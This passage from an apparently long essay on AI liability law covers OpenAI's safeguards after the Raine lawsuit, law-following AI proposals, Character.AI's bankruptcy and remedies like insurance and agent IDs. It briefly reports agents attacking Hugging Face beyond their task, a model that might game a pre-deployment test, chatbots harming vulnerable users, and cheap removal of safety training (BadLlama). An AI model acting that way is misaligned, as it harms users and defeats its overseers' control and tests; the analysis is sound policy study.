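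Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) compared the treatment of these groups. It also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which sent patients to civilian doctors for reasons unrelated to their health. It found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

So liability changed what doctors did, though the extra treatment had no visible benefit. The study could not rule out small effects on health, and it does not show how doctors would behave if no patient could sue. But it suggests that liability can make people defensive without making them more careful in any useful way. A chatbot developer could react similarly by training its model to end every conversation in which a user mentions sadness. A developer that feared defamation claims might likewise train its model to avoid questions about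 politicians.

The study therefore weakens the contrast between people and AI on one point, since incentives are an imperfect tool for both. The contrast remains at the last step, because OpenAI's managers can decide that ChatGPT should behave differently and training can still fail to make it do so.

### What OpenAI changed after August 2025

OpenAI's first changes were mostly controls around the model. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, restrict some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. It also began testing a router that sends sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer before it answers. In January 2026 it started estimating users' ages from their behaviour to apply stricter settings to apparent minors. These controls can work even if the model's dispositions stay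 the same, but each can fail, for example if a teenager opens a second account or is misclassified as an adult.

OpenAI also retrained GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, a post from October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the retrained model met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers on this subject from the retrained model than from GPT-4o.

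OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and recruited the clinicians. The 91% figure came from an automated grader, and when clinicians rated the same answers, they agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time. The figures are still evidence that retraining changed the model, because OpenAI applied the same standard to both versions. They are weaker evidence of how often ChatGPT still fails people, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases.

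The best-known outside test from that period found no such improvement. *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The group classified 43% of GPT-4o's answers and 53% of GPT-5's as harmful. With so few prompts, chance could explain the difference. OpenAI replied that the group had tested GPT-5 before the October update and through the API, without ChatGPT's extra safeguards. Both points are fair, so the test neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's later figures.

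The changes came after the lawsuit, but that does not show the lawsuit caused them. OpenAI published its plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued, so it must have begun the work earlier. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5, released almost three weeks before the suit, already gave at least 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. In September the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and in October California passed a law on companion chatbots. Either could have influenced OpenAI, as could its employees' distress at Adam's death.

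Comparing OpenAI with similar developers that had not been sued would help show whether the lawsuit changed how it trains its models, although a suit against one company may also lead others to change their training. Internal emails could be better evidence, and the plaintiffs may obtain some before trial. California generally does not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, so that defendants are not discouraged from making them. Its courts have allowed such evidence in strict-liability cases, which gives a cautious company some reason to hesitate before changing its models.

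### Keeping a model off the market

A company that cannot train a model to have the dispositions it wants can still protect the public by withholding the model. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do.

This option makes liability more useful than the long chain suggests, because a damages award that doesn't show engineers how to correct a model can still give managers a reason to keep it off the market until the engineers know how. The shelving doesn't show that liability had this effect on OpenAI, which had many other reasons for caution after the attack on Hugging Face. A company can also still use a withheld model internally, and most of the agents in that attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended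 to release.

Courts can also order a change directly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026), a New Mexico judge compelled Meta to overhaul its products for young users and added more than $500 million to a jury's award of $375 million. Meta is appealing. In their original complaint, the Raines asked for a similar order, including age checks and refusals on self-harm that users could not get around. Inspectors can easily see whether a company has installed age checks, but it is much harder to guarantee that no user can get around a refusal, because that depends on how the model responds to wording nobody has tried yet.

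An order of that kind would come close to specifying a model's values. A lawsuit that Bowen Wan's parents filed in October 2026 goes further. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to stop taking her medicine. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents rely on OpenAI's own Model Spec. Under the Model Spec, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The parents argue that advice about medicines deserved the same firm limit. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports OpenAI's response that Wan used GPT-4o, which it removed from ChatGPT the day after she died, and that newer models recognise such situations better.

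No court has ruled on the Wans' claims. A verdict for them would in effect rank a developer's rules for its model, though only for one past model and one kind of advice. It might also lead developers to publish vaguer rules, since plaintiffs can quote a clear ranking in court.

### Requiring AI agents to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, to refuse to break the law even if the people they work for tell them to, rather than relying on incentives alone. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that serves its principal loyally and obeys the law only when breaking it would harm the principal too much. Liability makes a henchman careful to avoid getting caught, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

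O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people obey the law partly from fear of sanctions and partly from respect for it. An AI agent does not fear prison, and if it also lacks respect for the law, it may break the law more readily than a person would. But developers design agents, so a legislature can require developers to build in that respect. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to a speed bump, which slows drivers without threatening a fine.

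They also argue that the law already requires obedience from existing artificial agents, namely corporations. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and a director who deliberately makes a company break the law violates her duty to the company. A human employee has no duty to carry out an illegal instruction, and soldiers must disobey some illegal orders. They worry that an aspiring dictator, who now needs the cooperation of many people who might refuse, could rely instead on a government staffed by AI agents that follow illegal orders.

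In the clearest example, a prison warden who wants to punish a prisoner for disrespect forges a doctor's note, and the pharmacist stops giving the prisoner a medicine he needs to save his sight. The prisoner can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue it, because it is not legally a person. He may also have no claim against the staff, whom the agent deceived, or against the state, if it has strong immunity. Replacing the warden with software may therefore leave him nobody to sue, so no lawsuit would push anyone to prevent the same harm in the future.

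O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring agents in such roles to pass a test of whether they follow the law before they are deployed. They are less sure what to require of private companies, because licensing could slow innovation and restrict people's freedom, but they suggest that developers might at least disclose how reliably their agents obey the law. They also consider letting people cancel contracts that a lawless agent induced them to sign.

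They prefer law to a developer's values because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about what it means. A developer's employees have no comparable authority to decide what millions of users may ask for. Engineers also wouldn't need to translate statutes into code, because language models can already read them.

The most serious objection to the proposal is that a statute can require a disposition without a lawsuit, but developers still have to produce it by training, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current methods do not guarantee success. A model that can read the law may still not follow it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on. A test before deployment could keep some bad models out of important jobs, but a model that recognised the test could behave well just to pass it.

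Deciding what the law requires is also difficult. An agent could predict how a court would rule, but its prediction should not include the chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. Many rules that bind the executive branch never reach a court. If all government agents followed the latest ruling, a single trial judge could change all their behaviour at once. Perfect obedience may not be desirable either, since some laws have changed because people broke them. O'Keefe and colleagues raise these problems themselves and leave most of them for later research.

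Some crimes require intent, which an AI agent may not be capable of. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent can still obey a law against fraud by never making false statements to obtain property. This approach suits preventing harm better than punishment, since the agent would also have to avoid some mistakes that the law forgives in people.

It is less clear what law-following would have meant for Adam Raine. California makes it a crime to deliberately help or encourage someone to die by suicide, so a law-following model should refuse to do either. But much of the complaint is about flattery and emotional dependence, which no criminal law clearly forbids. O'Keefe and colleagues would have AI agents follow basic tort law too, which mainly requires reasonable care. No statute specifies what reasonable care towards a lonely teenager requires of a model, and the San Francisco court has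 yet to decide.

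## Character.AI's bankruptcy: defendants who cannot pay or cannot be found

OpenAI could pay the Raines whatever a jury awarded them. Character.AI, a smaller company, is bankrupt, and families who made similar claims against it are waiting to learn how much it can pay. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its app lets people create and talk to chatbots, often modelled on celebrities or fictional characters.

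Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide earlier that year after forming an attachment to a chatbot named after a character in *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*.

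In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let all but one of her claims proceed. The defendants had argued that users have a constitutional right to receive what chatbots write. Dinçer (2025), in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, explains that the judge took this right to depend on a speaker who intends to express something, and did not find such an intention in a chatbot. Dinçer works for an organisation that helped to bring the case. The ruling is close to Ayres and Balkin's position on chatbots and free speech. The judge also treated the app as a product, which allowed the product-liability claims to proceed.

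In *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, Batt and Dinçer (2025) list three new suits by other families, over a 13-year-old girl's suicide, a 14-year-old girl's attempted suicide and the alleged sexual abuse of a 13-year-old girl by the app's chatbots. In autumn 2025 the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. In January 2026 the company, Google and the founders agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the terms were not public.

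The settlements did not cover state governments. Kentucky sued in January, and its Attorney General's *Complaint* names the two founders as well as the company. Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. By October, 46 states and territories were investigating.

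On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its creditors. Mint reports that the company put its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Running costs as well as legal costs bankrupted Character.AI. Infobae's *Disney pagará USD 20 millones a Character.AI por una licencia* (2026) cites a sworn statement by Character.AI's chief executive that advertising brought in about $2.5 million a month, while the company was spending $8.2 million. The company blamed legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The lawsuits also put off potential buyers and investors, according to court papers cited in *Disney наняла сотрудников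 Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026).

### What the claimants may receive

Character.AI announced two sales on 2 December. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* names the buyer of the app as Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund. Its bid is worth $32 million with other terms included. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to the technology. Neither sale was final, and the Delaware bankruptcy court had scheduled a hearing for 7 December.

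The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, or between 45 and 89 cents for each dollar of the liabilities the company listed. The families will probably receive a smaller share, because secured lenders and the lawyers running the bankruptcy normally get paid first, and people with injury claims share the remainder with other creditors. Disney had also paid $5.5 million of its $20 million in September, less than the company was losing in a month. Liability insurance could add to the total if the company has a policy that covers these claims.

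Reports conflict on how far the five settlements had progressed. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, says that they were neither final nor paid when the company filed for bankruptcy, but Infobae says that a California court approved the agreement in Garcia's case in July. The settlement amounts and Google's share of them are unknown. Google's involvement may matter more to these families than the bankruptcy court's decisions, because Google can pay and Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't automatically end claims against Google. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court refused to let a bankruptcy plan release third parties from victims' claims without the victims' consent.

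Families who had not settled are in a weaker position because bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against the company. States can usually continue cases to protect the public, but they cannot collect money ahead of other creditors. The states pressed for safeguards in the sale, and Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

### Value that left the company

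In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google agreed to license Character.AI's technology, rehire its founders and take on about a fifth of its staff. *New AI deal*, by Griffith and Metz, put the price at $3 billion (later reports say $2.7 billion). About $2.5 billion of that was to buy out shareholders, and Shazeer alone stood to receive at least $750 million. The buyout was at least 25 times the assets the company listed in 2026. Creditors can sometimes recover money that a company paid out while it was insolvent, or a payment that left it with too little capital. Either condition would be hard to prove here because the company kept operating for another two years.

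Disney's deal also moved value out of the creditors' reach. Disney hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and is expected to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the licence fee, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* says that Disney insisted on completing the licence through bankruptcy because of the legal risks. A buyer that takes over a whole business can inherit its liabilities. Disney took the staff and a non-exclusive licence, and its lawyers drafted a court order stating that the deal was not a merger. John Newman, a law professor and former competition official, told Infobae that decades of corporate law aim to stop buyers from taking a company's assets without its debts, but that nobody designed those protections for a deal like this one.

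State attorneys general objected that the hiring had discouraged other bidders. *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale* (Archer, 2026) reports their claim that Disney had secured the sale before the bankruptcy began. The judge let the process continue but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. The states' complaint is reasonable, though employees are free to leave a failing company whether or not Disney is hiring. Creditors of a bankrupt chemical company can at least sell its plant, but much of an AI company's value lies in employees who can resign and software that it can license to several buyers.

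Some of the people involved did not suffer either. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that most managers whom American authorities had held responsible for misleading accounts lost their jobs. Character.AI's founders, however, went back to Google, and its chief executive became Disney's chief technology officer. The chief executive had joined only after Setzer's death, so he was not a culprit escaping punishment. Still, these moves suggest that when AI talent is scarce, a company's failure may be a mild penalty for its staff.

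### Why a poor company takes too little care

An ordinary company can have as little reason to pay for precautions as an A-corp with few assets. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm's AI product has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected cost to society is 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million. A firm worth $75 million can lose no more than that, so its own expected cost is only 0.01 × $75 million = $0.75 million. A precaution that costs $2 million and halves the risk would cut society's expected cost by $5 million but the firm's by only $0.375 million. The precaution is worth its cost to society, but a firm that considers only its own money will not take it.

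Shavell pointed out that such firms also engage in too much dangerous activity. If the product earns $4 million, the firm gains by selling it even though the expected harm is $10 million. The firm also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because full cover would cost about $10 million and it expects to lose only $0.75 million without it.

The problem gets worse as a company nears insolvency, because a firm whose debts equal its assets has nothing left to pay a further claim. Character.AI may have been close to that point by October 2026. But it had restricted minors' use of the app a year earlier, when it still hoped to survive and had to satisfy regulators and investors. Shavell's calculation leaves out these pressures, so it describes only a tendency. That tendency is strongest when the harm far exceeds the company's assets, and Character.AI could probably have paid for a few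 individual cases.

### Punishing a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make AI companies take account of disasters they could never pay for. He argues that courts should award punitive damages in smaller cases, where the company can still pay, if its conduct also risked a catastrophe so large that no insurer could cover it or no court would survive to hear the case.

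Shavell's problem can illustrate the method. Suppose no insurer will cover the $1 billion accident, and the firm's product also has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident that does $2 million of harm. The firm already faces $0.75 million of the larger accident's expected cost, so $9.25 million is missing. A court can add it only if the minor accident happens, which is one time in five, so the award would have to be

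$9.25 million ÷ 0.2 = $46.25 million.

The firm can afford this. Taking the $2 million precaution cuts its expected punitive damages from $9.25 million to $4.625 million and its own expected loss in the larger accident by $0.375 million. These savings total $5 million, the same as society's, even if the minor accident remains just as likely.

Weil's proposal faces several obstacles in American law. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil wants them to drop. The award in the example is also about 23 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that a ratio above nine to one will rarely be constitutional. Finally, a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If it thought the risk was 1% when it was really 0.1%, it would award about ten times too much.

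A harder problem is that the firm must be able to pay the punitive damages. If the minor accident had only a 5% chance of happening, the award would have to be $185 million, and a firm worth $75 million would again be judgment-proof. The courts also need a minor accident to punish, and a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would not give them one. Weil's proposal therefore works best for rich developers whose systems give some warning, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that such warnings do occur.

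### Making companies insure

Weil would also require insurance, which deals more directly with firms like the one in Shavell's example. If the firm must have $1 billion of coverage to sell its product, an insurer will charge at least $10 million. If the insurer lowers the premium to $5 million for firms that take the precaution, the firm will spend $2 million to take it. If the product earns too little to pay either premium, the firm will withdraw it, and the public will be better off unless users gain a great deal that they do not pay for.

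This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it cannot, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same, so being careful does not lower a firm's premium. Insurers can check without understanding a model's weights, by testing the model, inspecting the company's monitoring and looking at its past incidents. But a test result may soon be out of date. If an insurer sets premiums once a year, the developer could replace the tested model before the next premium is set.

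Some insurers have started to exclude AI liabilities from their policies, so a strict insurance requirement could amount to a ban. It could also favour the largest developers, which can most easily afford the premiums. The Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States, offers a compromise. It requires the operator of a large reactor to buy $500 million of insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators must contribute to a shared fund. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. However, the insurance and the fund together provide only about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any harm beyond that.

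For harm on the scale of the Character.AI cases, insurance can work without such a fund. If the company had been required to carry $100 million (an invented figure) of cover for injuries to users, the families would have had a solvent insurer to claim against. The insurer would also have had a reason to ask about minors before Garcia raised the issue.

### Operators nobody can find

An insurance requirement does not stop people who ignore it and cannot be traced. Someone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run a fraud from a rented computer under a false name. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of one of Meta's open-weight models while keeping its general abilities.

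The victim of such a fraud could sue the developer that published the original model. A court might find that the developer was negligent in releasing a dangerous model, but blaming it for every later alteration would be harder. The developer also can't repair or withdraw the copies, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o. Police are more likely to find the operator by tracing payments and computer rentals than by examining the model, much as they would with a human fraudster.

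Identifiers for AI agents could help with this. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an identifier, with information that people dealing with the instance can check. An investigator could use the identifier to find out whom to question, and a platform could use it to exclude an agent that kept causing trouble. Senator Warner's draft bill and the A-corp registry rely on similar identification.

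Number plates identify cars, and they work partly because a police officer can see when one is missing. Websites receive enormous numbers of ordinary requests with no identifier, so an agent without one may pass for a person or a simple program. A bank could refuse to open an account for an unidentified agent, but someone answering a fraudulent phone call cannot check for an identifier. If every website demanded identification, people with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents, would lose that anonymity too.

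### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compare the problem to the treatment of animals in medieval England. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes their "canine agentic framework", which sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them:

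| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's business-advice chatbot | Fox: a copied and altered open-source model that gives bad coding advice |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents by themselves |

Owners are responsible for their dogs, and the law regulates pit bulls more closely than Pomeranians. People in medieval England mostly tolerated foxes and hunted down wolves. Weinstock and his colleagues do not necessarily want to eliminate the AI equivalent of wolves, but they want governments to keep such systems away from anything dangerous. Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that record an agent's owner, permissions and abilities. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, he suggests liability like a corporation's, along with compensation funds or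 insurance pools that the industry pays for.

The comparison of AI agents to pit bulls and wolves helpfully separates the danger of a system from the difficulty of finding someone responsible for it. It is less helpful where it treats a hidden owner as no owner. A wolf has no owner, but somebody usually pays for the computers an AI agent runs on. That person is more like the owner of a fighting dog who has removed its collar, and the police should look for him. Harvard Magazine uses the attack on Hugging Face as an example of a wolf, but those agents were escaped pit bulls, because OpenAI owned them and shut them down once it knew what they had done.

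A model's category may also change quickly. A model that gives harmless coding advice could become dangerous if someone retrained it to attack computers, and nobody would see the change from outside. Corporate liability for a true wolf would have the same weakness as the A-corp, because it would deter only an agent that cared about its assets.

### How law deals with people who cannot pay

Defendants who cannot pay or cannot be found are an old problem, and Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains why damages alone cannot solve it. Two of the conditions it gives for regulating conduct in advance are that injurers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause and that they may never be sued. A driver with no money, for example, has little to lose in a lawsuit and may avoid one altogether by leaving the scene.

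Prison deters people who have no money, because they still have their freedom to lose. It could deter a person who deploys an altered model to commit fraud, if the police can find him and prove his intent. It is less suitable for careless developers, since prison would be a harsh response to negligence, and it can't be used on the AI itself. Waiting is also less likely to help the police find a model than a human fugitive, who has to live somewhere and may eventually travel, as Volkswagen's Oliver Schmidt did. A copy of a model can sit unnoticed on a disk for years.

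Licensing works better than lawsuits against companies that cannot pay damages, because a regulator can refuse a licence before anyone is hurt. A state could have required Character.AI to show that its app was safe for minors before letting them use it. Regulators could also license companies that rent out large amounts of computing power and require them to check their customers' identities. Licensing is much weaker against people who run a small model at home. A regulator's best opportunity to control an open-weight model is before the developer publishes the weights, because they cannot be retrieved afterwards.

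Compulsory insurance can also work for AI companies that operate openly. But some drivers are uninsured or cannot be traced, and in Britain the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates the people they injure, using money from the insurance industry. Weinstock suggests that AI companies could finance a similar fund. It would help victims but would not deter the people who had harmed them, and careful companies would bear the cost.

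A specification of values would do little to fill this last gap. A government could require every developer to train its open-weight models to refuse to help with fraud, but the requirement would restrain someone who could remove the refusals for $200 no more than the threat of a lawsuit would. It would have more effect on a company like Character.AI, which controlled its own models and could have retrained them whether or not it could pay damages.
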